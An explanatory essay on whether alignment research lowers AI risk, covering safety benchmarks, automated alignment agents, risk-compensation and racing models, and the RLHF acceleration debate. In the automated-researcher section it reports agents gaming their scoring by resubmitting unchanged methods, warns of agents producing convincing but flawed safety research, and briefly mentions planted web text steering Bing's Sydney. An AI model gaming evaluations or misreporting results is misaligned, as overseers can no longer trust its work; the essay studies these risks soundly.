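Principal component analysis, a standard method, chooses the multipliers, w, that spread out the models' combined scores as much as possible. The resulting capability score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and −100 per cent means the reverse order. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of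 81.5 per cent.

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark in this selection of their results:

| Safety benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on human oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving chat replies that people like | 78.7% |
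| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with capability. A company could improve its score on one of these just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Other scores got worse as models improved, because more capable chat models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which group a benchmark would fall into, so they recommend measuring the correlation each time.

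The correlations don't show that any alignment technique causes a capability gain. The 26 models differed in size, training data and developer, and models trained with more compute tend to do better at most tasks. A high correlation means more capable models usually score higher on the safety test. A technique might still raise one model's safety score without changing its capability.

In one study of chat models, TruthfulQA scores closely followed capability. But when Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the model answered the benchmark's questions truthfully and informatively about twice as often, while its reading comprehension got worse. Greater general ability probably doesn't explain that improvement, though this is only a rough comparison because the two studies scored TruthfulQA differently.

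Ren and colleagues give another example, from tests of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, adds the error in the model's confidence to a quantity that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the score has a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. But when a researcher compares ways of correcting one model's confidence, accuracy may hardly change, and the Brier score can then measure the error in confidence.

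A low correlation also doesn't show that a technique leaves capability unchanged. Jailbreak resistance doesn't rise with capability across models, but a training method could still improve both in the same run. The correlations are therefore most useful to a funder when a developer compares two different models. To estimate how one technique changes c, the funder needs the comparison with a fixed starting model.

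Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to that comparison voluntarily. Early researchers studying how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used scores that controlled for general capability, but later ones gradually moved away from those scores. Ren and colleagues would rather build that control into the benchmark.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can now run many of these fixed-model experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that correct ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The models it tried to correct were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

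For each problem, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The agents shared results and code. The rules banned them from using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers, and another copy of Claude checked their code.

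The score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model behaved well in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that failed to improve the result on one or more benchmarks therefore scored zero overall.

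For all ten problems, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations, where another AI system tried to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

The agents also did well against people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours on each idea for solving seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it.

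Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported as its best.

To check capability, the researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge, school maths and following precise instructions. They rejected a method only if a score fell clearly more than chance could explain. With a few hundred questions per test, a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass.

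Knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten final methods, and maths scores did so for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, and for five of them the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if each score were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. The runs were not fully independent, because they used the same test questions and sometimes the same starting model. The true odds are therefore less extreme, but the loss is probably real.

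This differs from the RLHF results, perhaps because the models had different prior training. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions before RLHF, so it had a lot of room to improve. The small models in the 2026 study already had been, and they may have lost some of that ability while learning to avoid a particular failure. Instruction following is part of ease of use, so this side effect would lower d, if it changed d at all.

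In a further test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agent's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the agent had been using the same kind of audit to improve its results as the one that produced this score, and the audit covered only the ten known problems.

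Many alignment problems have no such score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents working on harder questions could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor humans notice. Developers could then believe a misaligned system was aligned.

### Using the same method for capability research

Little in this procedure is specific to alignment. An agent that proposes training methods, tests them and builds on the best could aim for higher maths scores instead of less deception. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so others could try replacing the safety tests with capability tests.

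Other researchers were already using agents to improve capability. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent receives a raw language model and a limited amount of computing, and has to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. When the test came out in March, models trained by the best agent scored an average of 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for versions trained by the models' own developers. The agents could beat human engineers on some narrow tasks with clear scores, and the alignment agents also did well on tasks of this kind.

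A later result came closer to the developers' level. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a run in which OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base. The agent raised the model's average score from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent. The official version scored 44.8 per cent, so the agent achieved about 79 per cent of the developer's improvement. The agent's version was better at using software tools but much worse at open-ended chat. The run covered only one starting model, so its result isn't directly comparable with the average from March.

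Better ways of organising the agents may help both alignment and capability research. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's results, the share of the gap the agents closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The researchers ran each version once, so these figures are only suggestive. Capability researchers use similar aids. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes systems that give agents a shared memory, a pool of useful data, or a fixed sequence of steps for training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks so that developers can train a model to do this work with less outside structure.

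The same type of system can therefore do some capability research. Training a small model for a known test is a small part of what AI companies do, and these results don't show how much agents would speed up the rest. The alignment study probably added little to c by itself, since similar agents for capability work already existed. A funder could measure research speed more directly by giving the same capability task to two versions of an agent, one with a new alignment technique and one without.

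Chen and colleagues worry that automating research may help alignment less than it helps capability. Serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix could take many long runs, while feedback on capability is easier to get. If automated research in the invented model halves m to 0.1 and also raises c, with everything else unchanged, total risk stays below the baseline until c reaches about 0.80.

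## Estimating how developers and users respond to a safer system

Experiments on a fixed model can show what a technique does to that model, but not what the developer will then do with it. A company that trusts its model more may release it to more people, give it riskier jobs or start training a more powerful one. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a system has become safer or seems to have. In the running example, this is one reason d, the chance of wide deployment, rises from 0.6 to 0.75. It may also explain part of the rise in r, the chance that race pressure leads a developer to cut safety checks, from 0.2 to 0.3. Both increases are guesses so far.

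### A rule for small risks

When a risk is small, it is roughly the hazard of each use multiplied by the amount of use. Suppose use grows as the hazard falls, and a number e describes how strongly:

use = A × hazard^(−e)

risk = hazard × use = A × hazard^(1 − e)

A is a constant that depends on the units. Economists call e an elasticity. If e is 0, nobody changes their behaviour, so halving the hazard halves the risk.

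| e | Use after the hazard halves | Risk after the hazard halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

At e = 1, the extra use cancels the improvement. Above 1, the safer system does more total harm than the less safe one did. Extra use can mean more customers, harder tasks, or longer stretches of work that nobody checks.

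The same rule can describe deployment in the running example. Once a dangerous system is in wide use, the chance that at least one of the two routes leads to catastrophe is 0.0788. Halving m to 0.1 lowers that chance to 0.0494. If d then rises from 0.6 to 0.75, e is about 0.48, so the example assumes a fairly strong response. With c and r at their original values, d would have to reach about 0.96 to cancel the whole benefit. Since d is a probability and can't exceed 1, a response through d alone could raise the total risk only slightly above its original level.

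### What a single laboratory would choose

The rule doesn't explain why e should be large or small. The economist Philip Trammell works through the reasons in *Notes on risk compensation*, using a model with one AI laboratory and no competitors. The laboratory maximises its expected utility:

expected utility = (probability of survival) × (utility given survival)

Catastrophe has a utility of zero. Two quantities determine the rest: S, the amount of safety work, and C, how capable the AI is or how widely the laboratory deploys it. People outside the laboratory do the safety work, and the laboratory then chooses C. In Trammell's main case,

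utility given survival = C + k

probability of survival = exp(−C/S)

Here exp is the exponential function, so exp(−1) is about 0.37, and k measures how much the laboratory prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. For most people k would be positive.

Raising C a little increases utility by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by the proportion 1/S. The laboratory keeps raising C until the two are equal, which gives C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. Suppose outsiders then double their safety work from 2 to 4:

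| k | C when S = 2 | Survival | C when S = 4 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 22% | 5 | 29% |
| 0 | 2 | 37% | 4 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 3 | 47% |

When k is zero, the laboratory doubles C and the benefit disappears. When k is negative, it less than doubles C, so the safety work still helps a little. When k is positive, it more than doubles C, and survival becomes less likely. If the laboratory in the last row had kept C at 1, survival would have risen from 61 to 78 per cent.

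Aeroplanes are a familiar example of the counterintuitive result for positive k. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, few people would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Safety work made flying worth the risk. In the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe, a laboratory likewise starts to take risks only once the system is safe enough to make them tempting.

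Trammell doesn't think this extreme result is typical. In the model, utility grows with capability without limit, but a real developer eventually faces costs or runs out of useful things to add. Aviation seems to have reached that point, because flying more recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. Airlines then had little reason to offset further safety work, so it made each flight much safer. Trammell expects a U-shaped relationship in such cases, where early safety work makes survival less likely and later work makes it more likely.

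The offset should therefore be small when safety worries aren't holding the developer back much. It also helps if the developer can't respond for years, because the world is safer in the meantime. If a technique mainly protects the medium-capability system that would have been released anyway, it gives the developer little reason to release the high-capability one it had withheld. Underestimating the improvement helps too, whereas a developer that overestimates safety takes more risk at every level. With k = 1 and S = 2, a developer that believes S is 4 would choose C = 3, and survival would fall from 61 to 22 per cent.

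People disagree about whether developers hold back much today. In the comments on Trammell's post, one reader argued that "meaningful restraint" was absent and might never appear, in which case safety work would have no compensation effect and would simply be good. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time but thought this could well change as AI became more capable. Developers have shown some restraint since then. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes compensation more plausible than it was, at least for that company.

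#### Different values or different beliefs?

Another reader objected to portraying a laboratory as having different values from everyone else. Many safety researchers also expect enormous benefits from advanced AI, so it might be hard to tell researchers on the two sides apart just by how they value different combinations of safety and capability. They may mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell accepted that this could be the bigger difference, though he still expected values to matter. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to hurry than someone who cares mainly about the distant future.

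The model's logic changes little if the two sides' estimates of the risk differ only by a constant proportion. Compensation changes more if they disagree about how much an extra piece of safety work helps. The reason for the disagreement also affects what a funder should pay for. If a laboratory is wrong about the facts, tests that reveal danger could persuade it to lower C. If it understands the danger and accepts more of it than the public would, better evidence won't be enough, and the funder may need to support rules that limit C directly.

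The first reader also argued that the laboratory that sees the least danger is the most likely to press ahead, so research that helps everyone assess the risk similarly could be valuable even if compensation is strong. He thought a lot of technical safety work already did this. A funder should use a lower e for that kind of work.

### When competition uses up the gain

Competition gives a laboratory another reason to use safety gains to pursue more capability. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modeled the trade-off between safety and performance in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of the model and explained the main results in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

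The model starts from a curve showing the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. To perform better, the company has to accept more risk. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so the company can either keep the same performance with less risk or build a stronger system at the old level of risk. If its rivals build stronger systems and it doesn't, it loses customers, so competition can eliminate the entire safety gain.

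The process stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further improvement would be too expensive. A company at the boundary can't convert extra safety into performance, so a breakthrough always lowers its risk. In one of the group's simulations, small safety advances had no effect on total safety. Risk fell only after the cost of safety dropped far enough for the companies to reach the boundary.

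This leads to the same conclusion as Trammell's model, that safety research does the most good when companies care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. When companies are somewhat careful, only a large advance is sure to help. The two models differ on how bad the worst case is likely to be. In the competition model, a breakthrough can raise total risk above its starting level, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the advance scales and who wins. The group considers that case highly unlikely in practice.

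The boundary argument assumes that the boundary is fixed, but an alignment technique such as RLHF may help researchers find new ways to improve performance. Some compensation could then occur even at the boundary, though Modeling Cooperation expects less of it. Modeling Cooperation also found that a safety insight lowers risk if it doesn't carry over to higher levels of performance, which fits Trammell's advice to protect the medium-capability system.

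#### Cheaper computing and the cost of safety

An alignment technique can also change how much a developer has to spend. RLHF, for example, let OpenAI use far less computing power to produce answers that people liked. The developer can spend the savings on safety or on a stronger product.

Mckay Jensen, Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu modeled a similar choice, in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of their paper, cheaper computing improves safety among identical competitors only when extra spending on both safety and performance raises safety faster than performance. If instead the cost of keeping a system safe climbs steeply as the system becomes more capable, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely.

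For an alignment technique, this suggests asking whether it still works cheaply on much larger models. If it does, it could help safety keep up as developers spend more. If it is cheap today but needs far more human checking with each new generation, it might mostly help developers afford the next generation.

Who gets the technique also matters. In the model, competitors spend more on safety when one of them is far ahead. A small lead can be especially bad, because the others may give up safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the leader is usually better for safety than helping those behind it, although this depends on the assumptions. Helping the more careful company can backfire, because it may push a less careful rival to take greater risks. A funder who publishes a technique can't assume that r will stay the same at every company.

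### Three racing models from 2026

In newer models of the AI race, companies choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster would hurt them all. The models differ on whether a safety advance slows the race or speeds it up, partly because they represent the advance in different ways.

#### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g, slower than full speed. There is no risk while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits.

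Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. The result is easiest to see if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each gains by racing.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and safe pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
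- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing no longer is.

Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The two limits are then 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.8 lies between them, so the firms could settle on a safe pace. Suppose a new containment method halves the hazard to 0.4. A firm now expects to earn more by breaking away than by pacing, so the safe arrangement collapses. Both firms race above the threshold permanently, and a disaster is eventually certain even at the lower hazard.

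Research that raises g to 0.75 but leaves the hazard at 0.8 has the opposite effect. The limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Pacing remains an equilibrium, but permanent racing does not. Faster safety progress lets the firms grow quickly without crossing the threshold, so they gain less by racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this holds more generally, though if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

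So an alignment project could lower r if it helps safety research keep up with capability, and raise r if it only makes overshooting less dangerous. Real projects will often do both. The model also leaves out harm to people outside the two firms. Firms that cared about this harm would find pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can hide new systems for a while before deploying them and build a longer lead before its rival responds.

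#### Deciding when to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, treats development itself as the source of danger. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk, and they keep earning from the technology they have.

A firm prefers to keep advancing its technology while the proportional gain in profit from going a little further exceeds the hazard rate of doing so. If two firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the gain no longer exceeds the hazard even on the optimistic assumption that its rival has frozen its technology.

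A safety advance that lowers the hazard leads firms to stop at a higher technology level. Suppose a firm's profit is proportional to its own technology level, t, when its rival's level is held fixed. The proportional gain from another step is then 1/t, and with a constant hazard λ the firms stop at about t = 1/λ. Halving the hazard doubles the level at which they stop and leaves the total risk unchanged, as in Trammell's case with k = 0. If the gains ran out sooner, the firms would stop earlier and some of the safety benefit would remain.

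The outcome is worse when firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, because a firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival follows. Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Strong distrust has the same effect, because a firm won't stop if it expects its rival to continue regardless.

#### A partial offset

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies how developers respond to a safer system. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing to devote to capability research. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, and going slower gives that knowledge more time to accumulate.

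In the main scenario, each laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research. The laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. These figures come partly from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative.

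Gan then makes safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the laboratories kept their research share at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they raise the share to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. In terms of total hazard over the period, e is roughly 0.25 to 0.35.

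Laboratories can also respond in the opposite direction, speeding up when safety research becomes less productive. When its productivity is a quarter lower than in the main scenario, they race at the highest speed the model allows instead of slowing down to compensate, because waiting no longer adds enough safety to justify falling behind. Safety progress can therefore encourage some restraint by making delay useful, which agrees with the effect of a higher g in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

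The partial offset depends heavily on the set-up. Each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't respond when a rival pulls ahead. Its share of computing for safety is also fixed. When Gan raised the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories increased their capability research to the remaining 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe was still 54 per cent. In a separate test, one laboratory slowed almost to a stop on its own, but the other two slowed only from 50 to 35 per cent. Better behaviour at one company may therefore do little to restrain the rest.

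### How people behave in experiments and on the road

The models show how a response could arise, but the size of that response comes from their assumptions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people making similar choices for money. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately.

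The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely.

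The analysis covered 338 people. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option this often:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but they weren't. Lowering the maximum from 60 to 10 per cent resembles a large safety advance. People responded by taking somewhat more risk, but far too little to cancel the benefit, and those two rows imply an e of about 0.08.

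The evidence for that figure is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. About 69 per cent of participants in that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other personal details, the difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

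Rivals had a stronger influence. After an opponent chose unsafely, a participant's odds of doing the same were nearly twice as high, at least when the participant had just played safe and was in an average position. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this pattern was less consistent. These exploratory findings don't establish cause, but they suggest that r may depend more on a competitor's last move than on how dangerous the technology is.

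#### Cars, racing and seat belts

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from driving. Peltzman (1975) concluded that drivers had offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, which would put e near 1. Trammell considers the evidence for a large effect especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series (Sobel and Nesbit 2007; Pope and Tollison 2010).

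Many other studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. Cohen and Einav found little when they studied seat-belt laws, and their result would put e much closer to 0.

Some of the disagreement may come from timing. Drivers need time to notice that cars have become safer and to change their habits, and governments may adjust speed limits even later. A study that covers only the first few years could miss these changes. Trammell also points out that drivers must compensate to some degree, since they would surely drive more carefully if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

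The difference between racing and ordinary driving probably has more to do with what people gain from risk. Going slightly faster gives a racing driver a better chance of winning, so he has a strong reason to speed up when safety equipment makes speed less dangerous, whereas an ordinary driver would save only a minute on a trip to the shops. The economic models show the same pattern, with strong compensation when fear of an accident was holding someone back from a large reward.

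#### Less careful supervision

Users can compensate too, by checking a system less once they trust it. Someone who has watched an AI agent complete a hundred tasks correctly may let it do the next one without approval. In the running example, this would raise o, the chance that oversight fails, above 0.3. Halving m and doubling o to 0.6 would leave the misalignment route as likely as before. If e were 0.5, o would rise only to about 0.42, and the route would be about 29 per cent less likely.

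A developer could estimate this from its own records by giving some users the improved agent and others the old one, then comparing how often each group approves actions without opening them and how often each group stops the agent. It should also plant a few harmless errors, because an experienced user who approves more actions may still be watching for the ones that matter. The share of planted errors that users miss is a closer measure of o than how often they approve actions or stop the agent.

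### Choosing a range for deployment and race pressure

Road-safety figures are weak guides to how AI laboratories will respond. A reckless driver risks their own life, while a developer would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. There are millions of drivers but only a few leading developers, whose decisions depend on one another. Researchers can count road deaths before and after a law, but they have no series of AI catastrophes to count, so they have to infer e from release decisions. The differences in incentives could make developers compensate less than drivers or more. A developer that ignores harm to others may already be working as fast as it can, which would leave it little scope to take more risk when systems become safer, but competition gives it a strong reason to use whatever scope it gains. NASCAR, where drivers also compete, is probably a closer comparison than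 ordinary driving.

For d, a funder could start with the fall in hazard from 0.0788 to 0.0494 and apply three values of e:

d after the research = 0.6 × (0.0788 / 0.0494)^e

| Case | e | d | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.60 | The developer was going to deploy anyway, as at the performance boundary |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.69 | A partial response, about the size in Gan's model |
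| High | 1 | 0.96 | The response uses up the whole gain |

The running example's 0.75 falls between the middle and high cases. A funder should move towards the high case if the developer has withheld models because of the fault that the technique fixes, and towards the low case if it has released them despite that fault. Before making the grant, she could ask the developer which models it held back and what test result would have changed its decision. e can exceed 1, but d reaches its ceiling soon afterwards.

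The range for r is harder to defend, because the models differ even on whether r rises or falls. If the research helps safety keep pace with capability, r might fall, say from 0.2 to 0.15. The experiment gives a rough upper end. Suppose the technique leads one company to cut its checks, and this multiplies its rival's odds of doing the same by 1.9, as an opponent's unsafe choice did in the experiment. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.25, which would become 0.475, or a probability of about 0.32. The running example's 0.3 is therefore near the top of a range of 0.15 to 0.32. The lower end of that range is invented and the upper end comes from people playing for a few pounds, so a funder should widen the range if she has no evidence about the companies involved.

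The funder also shouldn't treat d and r as unrelated. A company eager to release its improved model puts pressure on its rivals, so high values of d and r will tend to occur together. With m at 0.1, o at 0.3 and c at 0.55, total risk is 0.0147 if d and r are both at the bottom of their ranges and 0.0322 if both are at the top. The baseline of 0.02364 lies between these totals, so on this evidence she can't tell whether the project would lower total risk.

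## Estimating how much sooner things happen because of the research

An alignment technique that attracts money or makes research easier can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. People then have less time to study safety, pass laws and learn from the failures of weaker systems. The invented model has no dates, so a funder has to estimate separately how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the research, and how much the lost time matters.

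Two well-informed people have tried to estimate this for RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on the technique at OpenAI. He guessed that his part in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

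Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought RLHF had a far larger effect than that because it made ChatGPT a success. He put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed most of it to RLHF. Christiano put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at 1 to 4 weeks and attributed little of it to RLHF.

### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable", but they were counting different things. Habryka meant all spending on AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 per cent of that, a share Christiano was happy to accept.

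Most of the remaining gap came from estimating how much time the extra money would save. Christiano thought a lasting increase of 2 to 5 per cent would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. Habryka thought the extra money would go mostly to companies trying to build general-purpose AI directly, so each dollar would have three to five times the effect of an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this difference could explain the whole disagreement. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically.

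All these figures are guesses, and the total is one of the weakest. Another commenter thought $50 billion was closer to what the major companies could spend in a year. If so, $10 billion would be a much larger share of the total, and the same method would give a larger speed-up. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reports that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

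He also worried about competition. He expected heavy investment by Google and Microsoft to make regulation harder, and he thought both companies were less careful than the leading AI laboratories. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more, and that a sudden wave of AI products might make the public want regulation. In the running example, these effects belong under race pressure (r). A funder who has already raised r because of them would count them twice by also adding them to the weeks.

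Enormous investment in AI followed the launch of ChatGPT. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls the launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He also cites a figure that AI investment made up 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But nobody can observe how much of that money would have arrived without ChatGPT, or how much later it would have come.

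### Whether supervised training would have been enough

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate good example answers, without the reward model that RLHF uses. If supervised training would have produced an equally successful chatbot, RLHF caused almost none of the acceleration attributed to ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of that acceleration to RLHF, which would be 4 to 8 weeks or more.

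Christiano compared two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003. He thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become.

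Users disagreed about this. One, who had worked with the models most days for a year, saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 but not from 002 to 003. Another, who had tested 002 in conversation, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. The comparison is also imperfect, because the two models may have differed in their training data, and text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, which some researchers count as a form of reinforcement learning.

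In February 2023, the two sides also began arguing about Sydney, Microsoft's misbehaving Bing chatbot. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney's behavior as evidence that the next-best alternative to RLHF produced a product no company could sell. A commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, and that supervised training on highly rated answers could have worked much better. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, although their developers hadn't used RLHF either. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that without RLHF, Sydney would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT after Microsoft tried to fix it. Sydney could also search the web, where users planted text to steer it.

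Another comment suggested how Habryka and Christiano could both be partly right. RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but prevent many of its bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product. Tests of average quality would then show a small difference between the methods even if the product could not have launched without RLHF.

Later evidence favors Habryka's view but isn't conclusive. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying of the company's early chatbot Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Hassabis was comparing RLHF with "raw networks", rather than with a model that had good supervised training. Ngo states that Sydney had no RLHF, but gives no source. He also cites a finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. That was the original GPT-3, so the comparison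 can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised training.

### If someone else would have done it anyway

Replaceability is the extent to which others would soon have produced the same result anyway. Suppose others would have found a technique τ years later, and that in the meantime it accounts for a share s of the whole field's progress. By the time the others would have caught up, the field is ahead by

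t = s × τ

If a technique arrives two years early (τ) and accounts for 2 per cent of progress during those years, it brings later developments forward by about two weeks (t). If others would have produced the technique at the same time anyway, τ is zero and the research changes nothing. If they would have produced it later, the speed-up still counts, but t can't exceed τ even if all progress depended on the technique.

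Christiano thought replaceability was a "huge correction" to the $10 billion. He preferred to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought that without ChatGPT, the public would probably have discovered the power of language models when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 appeared about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so on that assumption ChatGPT could hardly have brought powerful AI forward by more than 15 weeks, and probably by much less.

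Christiano was also sure that someone would have used RLHF. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka pointed out that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano doubted that a warning would have stopped Schulman, who wanted to make useful things.

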